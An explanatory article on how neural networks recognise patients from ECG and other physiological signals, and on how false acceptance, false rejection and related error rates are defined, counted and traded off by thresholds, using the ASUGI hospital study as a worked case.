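# False acceptance and false rejection rates in neural-network patient identification from physiological signals

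## How does a neural network recognise a patient from a heartbeat?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Hospitals usually take a ten-second ECG through electrodes on the chest and limbs to look for disease. The shape of the recording differs from person to person but stays similar enough within one person that a computer can often tell whether two ECGs came from the same heart. Researchers do this with neural networks, programs that adjust a large set of numbers, called weights, until their outputs fit a collection of examples. Recognising people by traits of the body, such as a fingerprint, a face or an ECG, is called biometrics.

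Hospital staff sometimes file one patient's ECG under another's name, and a doctor who relies on it may diagnose or treat the wrong person. Seják, Sido and Žahour (2023) built the system in *ElectroCardioGuard* after a hospital asked for help with such errors in its ECG database. Records can also lack a patient identifier. Scagnetto (2026), in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, found none on 397,486 of the 1,140,500 ECGs from 2006 to 2020 held by ASUGI, the university health authority of Trieste. The label is normally all that ties a file to a person, but if the signal also carries identifying information, the hospital can check the label against it.

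Even without a neural network, a few standard measurements from an ECG can distinguish patients, though only weakly. In *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, an earlier paper on the same archive, Scagnetto (2026) took two ECGs from each of 14,369 patients, recorded 6 to 18 months apart, and reduced each ECG to eight such measurements. The rank correlation between two ECGs was about 0.955 when they came from the same patient and about 0.895 when they came from different patients. The correlation between different patients is probably high because the measurements fall in much the same order in everyone. For example, the main spike of a beat is always shorter than the beat's whole electrical cycle. Recognition improved sharply when Scagnetto gave neural networks the full waveform instead.

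### Which signals carry the trace

Researchers have also tried this with two other recordings. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) tracks the pulse of blood under the skin using a light sensor on the fingertip or wrist, like those in smartwatches. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp.

The ECG has the strongest evidence, though study counts do not always reflect this. *A PRISMA-based systematic review on advances in identity recognition and authentication* (Çokçetin and Uçar, 2026) covered 80 studies from 2018 to 2023 and found that the ECG was the most used signal. However, MobiHealthNews reported on a review of 72 studies of wearable devices in which 17 re-identified people from EEG and only eight from ECG.

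The number of people tested matters more than the number of studies, and it differs greatly between signals. After filtering, the ASUGI data covered 53,079 patients. For EEG, *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025) used data from 345 people, more than six times as many as any earlier study that followed people over several sessions. Evidence from neurological patients is even more limited. *EEG-Based Biometric verification in Epilepsy* (Patel, Vetrekar and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 people with epilepsy and 30 without. For PPG, *What the Heart Can(not) Tell* (Alecci, Laporte and colleagues, 2025) used existing recordings of 42 students at ordinary lectures, and methods that had worked well on laboratory recordings did far worse on these.

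### From recording to decision

The ASUGI system, for example, starts with a standard hospital ECG, which records twelve electrical views of the heart, called leads. The machine measures the voltage in each lead 1,000 times a second, so ten seconds of recording produces 120,000 numbers.

The next step is to clean the recordings. Scagnetto halved the data by lowering the rate to 500 measurements a second, after trials in which 1,000 gave almost no improvement and 250 gave markedly worse results. The system then rescales each lead by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, both calculated from the training recordings only.

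Other groups do much more preprocessing. Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cardiac Features*, filtered out slow drift and mains interference, cut the signal into single heartbeats of 0.8 seconds and discarded poor-quality beats. Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, condensed each ten-second ECG into one typical beat. It is unclear whether a network needs all these steps. When Seják and colleagues compared versions of their system with and without each step, rescaling clearly improved it, a filter against high-frequency noise made no reliable difference, and a filter against baseline drift made the results worse.

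The ASUGI network passes short filters of several widths along the cleaned signal in parallel, so that some respond to sharp features and others to broader ones. It then averages the responses over time and outputs 512 numbers, called the embedding of the recording. The embedding is useful for its position relative to other embeddings, because training has adjusted the network so that recordings of the same person lie close together. The individual numbers have no medical meaning. The system also scales every embedding to length 1, which makes each ECG a point on the surface of a sphere in 512-dimensional space.

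The system computes a comparison score from the embeddings of two recordings. ASUGI uses cosine similarity. Each embedding is a list of 512 numbers, and ASUGI multiplies the numbers at matching positions in the two lists, then adds up the products. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

There are other ways to score a pair of embeddings. Macierzanka and colleagues measure the straight-line distance between the two, each made of 128 numbers. This distance must be negated to give a score, because a smaller distance means a stronger likeness. Thiebaud and colleagues trained a second, small network that takes both embeddings and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Seják and colleagues did something similar with weighted distances.

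The system accepts two recordings as the same patient's if their score is at or above a threshold. In his earlier paper, Scagnetto reports a threshold of 0.305, the value at which false acceptances and false rejections were equally frequent. That corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so 0.305 already indicates unusual similarity, even though the angle is large.

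People choose the threshold separately, after training the network. Macierzanka and colleagues scored many pairs of recordings that they knew came from either the same patient or two different patients. They set the threshold where the score distributions of the two groups crossed, then applied it unchanged to new patients. Raising the threshold rejects more false matches but also more true ones.

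Under the plan of Seják and colleagues, a member of hospital staff would record an ECG and assign it to a patient. The system would then compute the ECG's embedding and score its similarity to the embeddings of that patient's earlier ECGs. If the similarity fell below the threshold, the system would raise an alarm.

When a patient has several earlier ECGs, the system has to combine the comparisons into one score. Averaging the old embeddings first worked badly, perhaps because one odd recording can pull the average towards another patient's. The best method tested scored the new ECG against each old one and gave more weight to the old ones that were consistent with the rest of the patient's file.

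Most of this also applies to other physiological signals. Fallahi and colleagues cut EEG recordings into one-second pieces of 46,500 values each, and their networks turned each piece into an embedding for comparison in the same way.

### Two ways to train the network

The older approach uses a classifier, a network that sorts ECGs by person. In *Deep Neural Networks for Biometric Identification Based on Non-Intrusive ECG Acquisitions*, Pinto, Cardoso and Lourenço trained a network on ECGs from the hands of 1,019 people and gave it one output for each person. The person whose output has the highest value is taken as the match.

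A plain classifier can only identify the patients it was trained on, which limits its use in a hospital. It has no output for a new patient, so adding one means training it again. A second hospital cannot use the same network because its patients are different people. The classifier also cannot report that a heartbeat belongs to nobody on its list. Alecci and colleagues trained a PPG classifier on 15 people, then tested it on increasing numbers of strangers, up to 27. Its performance fell as strangers were added because it identified each of them as one of the 15.

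The alternative is to train the network for the embedding itself, so that closeness means "same person" in general. Two training rules are common.

- **Triplet loss** works on three recordings at a time: an anchor A, a second recording P of the same person and a recording N of someone else. The penalty is max(0, d(A,P) − d(A,N) + α), where d is the distance between two embeddings, so it disappears only once the stranger's recording lies farther from the anchor than the owner's by at least the margin α.
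- **ArcFace** gives every training patient a reference direction on the sphere and rewards the network when a recording points nearer to its owner's direction than to anyone else's. During training it adds a fixed angle to the recording's angle from its owner's direction, so the recording has to match its owner with room to spare.

For the second rule, ASUGI trained with an added angle that grew to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. At that setting, a recording 40 degrees from its patient's direction is treated in training as if it were 69 degrees away, which lowers its cosine from 0.77 to 0.36. The network can reduce the penalty only by moving that patient's recordings closer together.

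ArcFace is itself a form of classification, with one output for each of 11,647 training patients in the ASUGI case. But Scagnetto removes these outputs after training and keeps only the part of the network that produces embeddings. He then tested it on 20,716 patients who had no recordings in the training set, which is called a patient-disjoint test.

Seják and colleagues doubted that a network trained to classify known patients generally produces embeddings whose cosine similarity is meaningful for unknown patients, because the classification layer may do part of the separating. ArcFace partly answers this objection because it trains the embeddings on the same angles that the system later uses for comparison.

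It is not well established that ArcFace beats triplet loss on ECGs. Scagnetto chose ArcFace because it had done better in his earlier experiments, but those compared the two only on tables of thirteen measurements, where ArcFace was slightly better. He tested only ArcFace on full waveforms.

### Checking one name, or searching for an owner

A hospital can use an embedding network for verification or search. Verification checks whether a recording belongs to one named patient. Search compares the recording with a whole gallery, meaning the stored recordings of many patients, and ranks them by score. Verification can catch a mix-up, and a search can then suggest whose ECG it was. Finding the owner of one of the 397,486 unlabelled ASUGI recordings would take a search, because there is no name to check.

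Thiebaud and colleagues write that search, unlike verification, generally requires retraining whenever a new person joins. This is true of classifiers, which most published search systems use. A system with an embedding network can add a new patient without retraining, by storing one more entry in the gallery.

A reader needs to know whether a search result comes from a closed-set test, in which the ECG's owner is always in the gallery. A system can pass such a test by always naming its best match. Macierzanka and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an intruder could re-identify people in anonymous research data, built galleries of 100 to 20,000 ECGs in which exactly one belonged to the person they were looking for. The large ASUGI test is also closed, because it compares every ECG with all the others and every patient has at least two.

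In an open-set test, the ECG's owner may not be in the gallery, so the system again needs a threshold that lets it reject every candidate. Scagnetto ran such a test in his earlier paper, with a gallery of 5,000 stored recordings, 2,000 queries from people in the gallery and 6,000 from people who were not. Real archives are open sets, because an unlabelled ECG may be the only one its owner ever had. Scagnetto names the closed set as the main limitation of his larger study.

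Verification avoids this difficulty. When a stranger's ECG ends up in Mrs Rossi's file, the check compares it only with her earlier recordings, so it doesn't matter whether the stranger has a file too.

The network can check a patient only if there is an earlier ECG to compare with the new one. Scagnetto points out that patients without one are also left out of the error rates of a verification test. Such patients are common. Of the 191,355 ASUGI patients with a valid identifier, only 92,523 had at least two ECGs more than 30 days apart. In PTB-XL, a public German collection that Seják and colleagues used, 18,869 patients share 21,799 recordings, so at least 84% of them have just one.

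The first ECG filed under a patient's name becomes the standard for later ones. If staff misfile that one, no check can detect the error, and the patient's own next recording will appear to belong to someone else. Seják and colleagues included a related effect in their hospital simulation, where every error the system missed entered the database and counted as genuine in all later comparisons.

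## What exactly do the two error rates count?

When hospital staff file an ECG under Mrs Rossi's name, they claim that the recording came from Mrs Rossi. The claim is either correct or wrong, and the system either accepts or rejects it, so it can make two kinds of error. Two fractions measure how often each one happens:

- **False acceptance rate (FAR)** = wrong claims that the system accepts ÷ all wrong claims
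- **False rejection rate (FRR)** = correct claims that the system rejects ÷ all correct claims

Both definitions follow *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). In a separate vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2022) add that the person making the claim need not be the one whose body produced the signal. In a hospital, the claim is usually just the name or number that a staff member attaches to the file.

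Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 patients, each with one stored ECG and one newer ECG, and compares every newer ECG with every stored one. Each of the million comparisons tests a claim that the two ECGs come from the same patient, and only 1,000 of these claims are correct. Suppose also that the system has the same error rates as Scagnetto's network, which accepted 90.8% of correct claims at a FAR of 0.1%.

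| | System accepts | System rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 908 | 92 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |

The FRR is 92 ÷ 1,000, or 9.2%, and the FAR is 999 ÷ 999,000, or 0.1%. Each rate uses only one row of the table because the denominators are different groups of claims. The system can therefore make about eleven times as many false acceptances as false rejections here, although its FRR is 92 times its FAR.

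### Why one accuracy figure is ambiguous

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. It mixes the two rows, so it depends on how many claims of each kind the testers happened to include. If w is the share of claims that are correct, then

accuracy = 1 − w × FRR − (1 − w) × FAR.

The next table shows the results of this formula for the same system (with the same FRR of 9.2% and FAR of 0.1%) and for two useless systems.

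| Mix of claims | The system above | Rejects everything | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct in 1,000 | 99.89% | 99.90% | 0.10% |
| Half correct | 95.35% | 50% | 50% |
| 999 correct in 1,000 | 90.81% | 0.10% | 99.90% |

In the top row, which is the test on 1,000 patients, a program that always says "different patient" is slightly more accurate than the real system. The bottom row is closer to ordinary filing, where most labels are right, and a program that never raises an alarm is much more accurate than the real system. Accuracy is independent of the mix of same-patient and different-patient comparisons only when the FAR and FRR are equal.

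In papers on search, "accuracy" often means the share of recordings for which the system names the right owner. This share can be high even when verification is poor. *Hear the Heartbeat in Phases* (2026) describes a network that named the right person for 97.48% of recordings in ECG-ID, a public collection. When it had to accept or reject identity claims, its equal error rate, the value at which FAR and FRR coincide, was 9.9%. On another collection, MIT-BIH, it named the right person 99.75% of the time and had an equal error rate of 0.11%.

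The gap on ECG-ID probably arises because identification only requires a recording to score higher against its owner than against anyone else. A noisy recording that scores low against everybody can still meet that requirement. Verification applies the same threshold to every recording, so it rejects the noisy one.

A network can also do better at checking claimed identities than at searching for the right patient. Scagnetto's network accepted 90.8% of correct claims at a FAR of 0.1%, but it ranked the right person first in only 81.2% of searches, where that person had to outscore every other patient in a large gallery.

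### Recordings too poor to compare

Some ECGs never reach the comparison step, for example because a loose electrode or the patient's movement left the software with no usable signal. A test can count these recordings or leave them out, and the choice changes the error rates.

ISO/IEC (2021) uses separate names for errors in comparisons and errors in claims. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of completed different-patient comparisons that the system calls a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of completed same-patient comparisons that it calls a non-match. Both rates exclude unusable recordings, whereas FAR and FRR include them because those rates describe what happens to claims.

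*Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) makes the same distinction, counting FMR and FNMR over single comparisons and FAR and FRR over transactions. A transaction is everything the system does to settle one claim, including any repeated attempts.

Let FTA, for "failure to acquire", be the share of recordings too poor to use. (ISO/IEC abbreviate this share as FTAR and keep FTA for a single failure.) If the system gets one attempt per claim, the standard gives

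FRR = FTA + FNMR × (1 − FTA)

FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA).

The system rejects a correct identity claim if the recording is unusable or the comparison wrongly shows no match. It accepts a false claim only if the recording is usable and the comparison wrongly shows a match.

Scagnetto uses the term FAR, but the figures come from comparing pairs of stored ECGs, so under the standard they are an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 9.2%. Suppose 5% of a hospital's new ECGs are unusable. Of 1,000 correct claims, the system rejects 50 without a comparison and wrongly rejects 9.2% of the other 950, about 87. That makes 137 rejections, an FRR of 13.7%. Of 100,000 wrong claims, 95,000 reach the comparison and 95 pass, so the FAR is 0.095%.

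Researchers can therefore lower the FNMR by discarding more recordings, without any benefit to patients. If a stricter quality filter discarded 20% of ECGs and cut the FNMR from 9.2% to 3%, the FRR would rise from 13.7% to 22.4%. ISO/IEC require testers to report the failure rate along with the quality settings that produced it.

The formulas also assume that the system rejects the claim when a recording is unusable. That suits a locked door, which stays shut if the scanner cannot read a finger. A hospital has to decide what to do, because it may want to keep a poor ECG. If it files unusable ECGs without a check, they count as acceptances, and the formulas become

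FAR = FTA + FMR × (1 − FTA)

FRR = FNMR × (1 − FTA).

With the same numbers and the same network, the FRR falls to 8.7% and the FAR rises to 5.1%, more than fifty times the earlier figure. Nearly all the mix-ups that get through are now ones the system never examined, and a paper that reports only an FMR of 0.1% would leave them out.

### One claim, several comparisons

A claim can also involve more than one comparison. Staff might allow up to three ECG attempts before rejecting a claim. If the attempts were independent, the FRR in the example would drop from 13.7% to 0.26%, because all three would have to fail. The FAR would rise from 0.095% to 0.28%, because a stranger would get three chances.

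The attempts are not independent, though, because a patient whose heart has changed since the stored ECG will probably fail all three. ISO/IEC warn that such estimates can be quite inaccurate and require testers to measure the rates on complete transactions.

FAR can also differ from FMR when a patient has several old ECGs. If the system accepted a new ECG that matched any one of five, an FMR of 0.1% could produce an FAR of up to 0.5%. Combining the five scores into one would give a different FAR, so testers have to measure FAR with the rule that the hospital will use.

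The stored ECG can be unusable as well. ISO/IEC call this a failure to enrol and offer "generalized" rates that include it. For tests on existing archives, the generalized rates are

generalized FRR = FTE + (1 − FTE) × FTA + (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × FNMR

generalized FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA) × (1 − FTE),

where FTE is the share of stored recordings too poor to use. If that share is also 5%, the example's FRR rises again, from 13.7% to 18.1%, and its FAR falls to 0.090%.

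### Whose comparisons, and whose labels?

Even when every recording is usable, the FNMR can mislead because its denominator counts same-patient pairs rather than patients. A patient with n ECGs supplies n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a patient with two supplies one pair and a patient with twenty supplies 190. In a test of 100 patients with two ECGs each and one heart patient with twenty, that one patient supplies 190 of the 290 pairs.

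If the network fails on 5% of the ordinary patients' pairs and 30% of the heart patient's, the FNMR is 21.4% over pairs but averages 5.2% over patients. Mansfield and Wayman prefer averages over people, to keep heavy users from dominating. ISO/IEC suggests weighting each person's errors in inverse proportion to their number of attempts. Which average is better depends on the use. A hospital forecasting its number of alarms should weight each patient by the number of new ECGs it records, not by the number of pairs.

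Testers must also know which claims are correct. ISO/IEC define a true claim as one known to be true from information outside the biometric system. They distinguish "mated" recordings, which come from the same person, from a "match", which is only the system's decision.

Tests on a hospital archive use patient labels to determine whether two recordings come from the same person, and a mix-up can make a label wrong. Suppose 0.5% of the pairs labelled as the same patient actually come from two people. The network correctly rejects almost all of these pairs, but the test counts each rejection as an error, so a true false non-match rate (FNMR) of 9.2% is measured as about 9.65%.

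According to the ISO/IEC testing standard, mistakes in collecting and labelling data can easily outnumber the errors of the system under test. Removing every pair that the network flags as suspicious would also remove the network's own failures, so the standard recommends that corrections should not be based solely on the output of the algorithm under test.

### A false acceptance rate that comes from a classifier

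A classifier assigns each recording to one of N known patients and has no threshold for accepting a claimed identity. Papers on classifiers often report a FAR anyway, using the one-versus-rest method. For each patient, the researchers count how many of the other people's recordings the classifier assigned to that patient, then combine the results for all N patients.

Suppose a classifier sorts 900 ECGs, ten from each of 90 patients, and gets 18 wrong. Its error share e is 2%. Each ECG could be falsely accepted as any of the 89 other patients, so there are 900 × 89 = 80,100 possible false acceptances across all patients. Each misclassified ECG was assigned to exactly one wrong patient, so there are 18 actual false acceptances. The FAR is 18 ÷ 80,100, or about 0.022%.

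In general, with n recordings per patient, the classifier makes e × n × N errors and the denominators add up to n × N × (N − 1). The result is

one-versus-rest FAR = e ÷ (N − 1).

The system assigned one recording in fifty to the wrong patient, even though its FAR was only 0.022%. The FAR also falls as the number of patients in the test grows, even if the classifier gets no better. With 1,000 patients and the same 2% of errors, it would be 0.002%. Picking one of the 90 patients at random would give a one-versus-rest FAR of only 1.1%.

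One-versus-rest counting can also inflate accuracy. Each misclassified ECG produces two wrong yes-or-no answers, one for its owner and one for the patient it was assigned to. The 18 misclassified ECGs therefore produce 36 wrong answers out of 900 × 90 = 81,000, which gives an accuracy of 99.96%, although the classifier identified the right patient for only 98% of the ECGs.

The 0.022% figure is correct for one narrow use. Suppose a hospital accepts a claimed identity only when it matches the classifier's top choice, and every ECG comes from one of the 90 patients. If a patient is wrongly claimed to be one of the other 89, chosen at random, the system has a 0.022% chance of accepting the claim. But if the ECG comes from a stranger, the classifier must still choose one of the 90, and that choice has a 1 in 90 chance of matching a randomly claimed identity. The FAR for strangers is therefore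 1.1%, about fifty times higher.

A paper's description of its FAR does not always make clear which counting method the researchers used. *CrossStateECG* (2025), on recognising people at rest and after exercise, reports accuracy, FAR and FRR. It describes FAR as the probability of taking an unauthorised user for a legitimate one, which fits either method. It reports an accuracy of 97.80% for the resting ECGs of 90 people. One-versus-rest counting would give a FAR of about 0.025% from that accuracy alone.

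A reader can check any such paper by multiplying its FAR by N − 1 and comparing the result with the share of recordings assigned to the wrong person. If the two are about equal, the FAR was probably calculated one-versus-rest and gives no information beyond the accuracy.

### Translating between vocabularies

Medical papers usually report sensitivity and specificity, and machine-learning papers report recall or false positives. These terms all depend on which outcome the researchers call "positive". Someone building a recogniser will probably choose "same patient", while someone trying to catch filing errors may choose "mix-up". The table gives the values under both definitions for an FRR of 9.2% and a FAR of 0.1%.

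| Term in the paper | If "same patient" is positive | If "mix-up" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, recall, true positive rate | 1 − FRR (90.8%) | 1 − FAR (99.9%) |
| Specificity, true negative rate | 1 − FAR (99.9%) | 1 − FRR (90.8%) |
| False positive rate | FAR (0.1%) | FRR (9.2%) |
| False negative rate | FRR (9.2%) | FAR (0.1%) |

So one system can have a sensitivity of 90.8% in one paper and 99.9% in another. The table omits precision, the share of positive results that are right, because, like accuracy, it depends on the mix of claims.

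The meanings of "Type I error" and "Type II error" depend on the starting hypothesis. Mansfield and Wayman treat the claim as the hypothesis, so rejecting a correct claim is a Type I error. A researcher who starts from the hypothesis that two recordings come from different people would use "Type I" for accepting a wrong claim.

"Impostor" is another misleading term. Many papers use it for any comparison of recordings from two different people, although nobody in a hospital mix-up is pretending to be someone else. ISO/IEC replaced "impostor" with "non-mated" in its vocabulary, partly because these comparisons do not model a real impostor well. The comparisons are a better model of an accidental mix-up, because the stranger's ECG is an ordinary recording with no attempt at imitation.

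### When the claim is that a patient is new

Every claim so far has been that an ECG belongs to a particular patient, which ISO/IEC call a positive claim. A negative claim states that a person is not the source of any stored recording. Hospital staff make one when they open a new file for an unconscious patient without identity papers, because they assume the hospital doesn't already have a file for them.

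When a patient claims to be new, a false match causes a false rejection, because the system matches the patient to a stored ECG and rejects a correct claim. A false non-match causes a false acceptance, because the system misses the patient's existing file and accepts a wrong claim.

If a database contains a single ECG and staff open a new file whenever a recording is unusable, the FRR for the claim "this patient is new" is 0.095% and the FAR is 13.7%, the reverse of the earlier rates for a positive claim. In a real database the FRR would be higher, because each extra stored ECG gives a new patient another chance of a false match.

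Mansfield and Wayman found that the literature used the terms inconsistently. When a sample wrongly matched somebody else's record, writers on door locks and similar systems called it a "false acceptance", while writers on large identification databases often called it a "false rejection". Mansfield and Wayman proposed that "acceptance" and "rejection" always refer to the person's claim.

*Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* (Biometric Update, July 2026) covered a workshop where Wayman explained that the terms still conflict. Wayman expects a new edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary in 2027. For hospital systems, the safest terms are FMR and FNMR, because the meaning of a false match doesn't depend on what the person was claiming.

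## What happens to the two rates when the threshold moves?

A recognition system with a higher threshold rejects more wrong claims but also more correct ones, so its FAR and FRR depend on the threshold.

The trade-off arises because some same-patient comparisons score lower than some different-patient comparisons. Suppose researchers score many ECG pairs and plot how often each score occurs, with one curve for each type of comparison. Same-patient scores are higher on average, but the curves overlap because some patients' ECGs change between recordings and some strangers have similar ECGs.

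Let same(s) and diff(s) be the heights of the two curves at score s, with an area of 1 under each curve. At a threshold t, each error rate is the area on the wrong side of t:

- **FAR(t)** = ∫ diff(s) ds, over all scores s ≥ t
- **FRR(t)** = ∫ same(s) ds, over all scores s < t

Raising the threshold t turns some acceptances into rejections and never the reverse. Some of those acceptances were false, so the FAR falls, and others were correct, so the FRR rises.

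In an invented system, the scores form two bell curves (normal distributions). The different-patient scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the same-patient scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Threshold | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.30 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.13% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.003% | 25.2% |

Moving the threshold cannot lower both rates at once, because that requires less overlap between the two score distributions. For example, if the standard deviation of the same-patient scores fell from 0.15 to 0.10, a threshold of 0.35 would give an FAR and an FRR of 0.6% each.

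Using more signal for each decision can reduce the overlap. When Fallahi and colleagues used four one-second pieces of EEG instead of one, the equal error rate (EER) fell from 10.28% to 6.22%. With 32 pieces, it fell to 4.59%.

Rescaling the scores, for example by doubling them or adding 0.2 to each, does not change their order, so the same pairs of error rates occur at different thresholds. *t-EER* (2023) explains that the EER depends on how much the score distributions overlap, not on the scale of the scores. A threshold of 0.305 chosen for one network therefore can't be assumed to suit another, whose scores may be on a different scale.

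### Drawing the whole trade-off

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true acceptance rate (TAR), which is 1 − FRR, against the FAR at each threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a random same-patient pair scores higher than a random different-patient pair. The AUC is 0.5 for a system no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

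The AUC gives equal weight to every FAR from 0 to 100%, so FARs below 0.1% get only a thousandth of the weight. A system can therefore have an excellent AUC and still perform badly at a strict threshold. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) compared seven pretrained systems that recognise faces, voices, irises or fingerprints. At an FAR of 0.1%, one voice system with an AUC of 0.975 accepted only 45.3% of correct claims, while another system with an AUC just 0.024 higher accepted 94.9%.

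A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the FRR against the FAR, with both axes stretched to make small rates easier to read. If the genuine and impostor scores each follow a bell curve, the DET curve is a straight line on the usual scale, and its slope depends on how widely each set of scores spreads. Ahmed and Imtiaz recommend the DET curve as the main graph in any report, in line with the ISO/IEC testing standard, which also calls for error rates at stated operating points and an uncertainty interval for each.

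Neither curve has the threshold on an axis. A hospital could learn from a DET curve that an FAR of 0.1% comes with an FRR of 9%, but it would still need to know which threshold score produces those rates.

### What the equal error rate leaves out

At the EER threshold the two error rates are equal, so the share of wrong decisions equals the EER whatever the proportion of genuine to impostor claims. The best threshold for a known proportion gives a share no higher than the EER. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) conclude in *Out of a hundred trials* that the EER is an upper limit on the share of wrong decisions, provided the threshold suits that proportion.

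There is rarely a reason to run a system at that point, though. *Towards an Accurate ECG Biometric Authentication System with Low Acquisition Time* (Arteaga Falconi, 2020) contrasts a bank vault, where rejecting many customers is acceptable if it keeps thieves out, with a phone, whose owner unlocks it too often to tolerate frequent rejections.

Two systems with the same EER can have very different FRRs at a strict FAR. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested several methods on the ECG-ID collection in *From ECG Signals to Representative-Morphology Heatmaps for Biometric Recognition*, and the table shows three of these methods.

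| Method | EER | FRR at an FAR of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 5.50% | 13.5% |
| InceptionTime, a larger network | 5.53% | 24.7% |
| Direct comparison of averaged heartbeats, no training | 9.11% | 16.4% |

The two networks have almost the same EER, but the larger one rejects nearly twice as many correct claims at the strict setting. The untrained method has by far the worst EER, yet it rejects fewer correct claims than the larger network at that setting.

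The test included only 19 people, with 55 same-person and 285 different-person comparisons, so an FAR of 1% or less allows at most two false matches. The network figures are averages over five training runs, and the larger network's FRR varied considerably between runs. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

Ahmed and Imtiaz found a smaller reversal in a much larger test, with two million different-person pairs of face photographs. FaceNet had the lower EER, 3.9% against 4.4% for ArcFace, a face network trained with the ArcFace rule. But at an FAR of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 92.2% of correct claims and FaceNet 91.4%. Resampling the pairs gave the same order every time, although they caution that this method can understate the uncertainty because each person appears in many pairs.

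Reporting the TAR at a fixed FAR avoids this problem by stating the operating point, but it describes only that point. A reader who needs the TAR at an FAR of 1 in 10,000 cannot work it out from the TAR at 1 in 100. Papers that fix different FARs are also hard to compare.

### The ASUGI study as a worked case

Scagnetto's February 2026 study of the ASUGI archive reports both kinds of figure for many patients. He kept patients with at least two ECGs more than 30 days apart and took at most ten ECGs from each. He dropped recordings with extreme measurements, such as a heart rate above 120 beats per minute, and used only ECGs from one model of machine. That left 164,440 ECGs.

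The training set had 60,153 ECGs from 11,647 patients, each of whom had at least four. The test set had 52,299 ECGs from 20,716 patients, although the paper's conclusion gives the number of patients as about 23,000. Scagnetto kept a third group of patients for validation. Pairing every test ECG with every other gave about 1.37 billion comparisons.

The network's EER was 2.53%. Its FRR was 9.2% at an FAR of 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier examples, and 18.0% at an FAR of 1 in 10,000.

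Moving the threshold from the EER point to an FAR of 1 in 1,000 removes about 96% of the false acceptances and makes false rejections 3.6 times as common. The next tenfold cut in the FAR roughly doubles the false rejections.

The EER would have been a poor guide to these results. If both sets of scores formed bell curves of equal width, an EER of 2.53% would imply an FRR of about 21% at an FAR of 1 in 1,000 and about 42% at 1 in 10,000. The actual FRRs are less than half as large. They are consistent with same-patient scores spreading about 1.7 times as widely as different-patient scores, which is plausible because some patients' ECGs barely change over the years and others change a great deal.

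The AUC is even less informative. Scagnetto reports a nearly perfect AUC of about 0.9965 for a sample of comparisons between embeddings, even though a strict threshold would reject almost one correct claim in five.

### Thirteen measurements against the full waveform

In the same study, Scagnetto trained a network on 13 standard measurements that the ECG machine's software computes. They include the heart rate, the lengths of the main intervals, the directions of the heart's electrical waves and the times when the waves start and stop. Five of the 13 can be calculated from the other eight, so they add little information. He also trained networks on the full waveform at three sampling rates.

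| Input to the network | FRR at FAR 1 in 1,000 | FRR at FAR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 measurements | 72.0% | 88.8% |
| Waveform, 250 measurements a second | 19.0% | 37.6% |
| Waveform, 500 a second | 10.4% | 21.0% |
| Waveform, 1,000 a second | 9.2% | 18.0% |

At an FAR of 0.1%, the network trained on the 13 measurements accepted 28% of correct claims, while a score with no information would accept 0.1%. The network still rejected 72% of correct claims, so a hospital could hardly use it.

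The richer signal may not explain the whole gap between the measurements and the waveform, because Scagnetto also improved the waveform network by rescaling the signals differently and training on more ECGs.

The choice of input affects the FRR more at the stricter FAR. Raising the sampling rate from 250 to 1,000 measurements a second cuts the FRR by about 10 percentage points at an FAR of 1 in 1,000 and by almost 20 at 1 in 10,000.

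These figures apply to fairly ordinary ECGs from one type of machine in one health authority, and results at other hospitals may differ.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

A hospital has to choose its threshold before it sees the recordings that the system will judge. Researchers can imitate this by dividing their patients into three groups:

1. They train the network on the first group.
2. They score pairs from the second group, called development data, and choose the threshold by a rule, such as "the lowest threshold with an FAR of at most 0.1%".
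3. They apply that threshold unchanged to the third group, the test patients, and report the FAR and FRR that result.

The FAR on the test patients will probably differ from 0.1%, and the gap indicates how far the rate might drift when the hospital starts using the system.

Choosing the threshold on the test data makes the result look better than it is. Suppose a test contains 285 different-patient comparisons, and the researchers set the threshold just above the highest of those scores. The measured FAR is then zero. If they add one more different-patient comparison of the same kind, each of the 286 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one has a 1 in 286 chance of exceeding all the others. The expected FAR on new comparisons is therefore about 0.35%.

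This effect shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Scagnetto chose the threshold of 0.305 on the test set itself, but with more than a billion comparisons, this probably made the published rates only slightly better than they would be for other patients of the same kind. Still, those rates do not test a threshold fixed in advance, which the validation group of another 20,716 patients could have supplied. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also chose their thresholds on the test scores, but with a sample of 285 comparisons, chance could have affected the rates much more.

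Many older ECG results may have a similar problem. According to *Using beat-to-beat heart signals for age-independent biometric verification*, a comparison of almost 40 ECG methods listed EERs from 0.2% to 19.15%, and most of these seem to come from validation sets rather than test sets. Researchers normally use a validation set to tune a system, so error rates on it tend to be too low.

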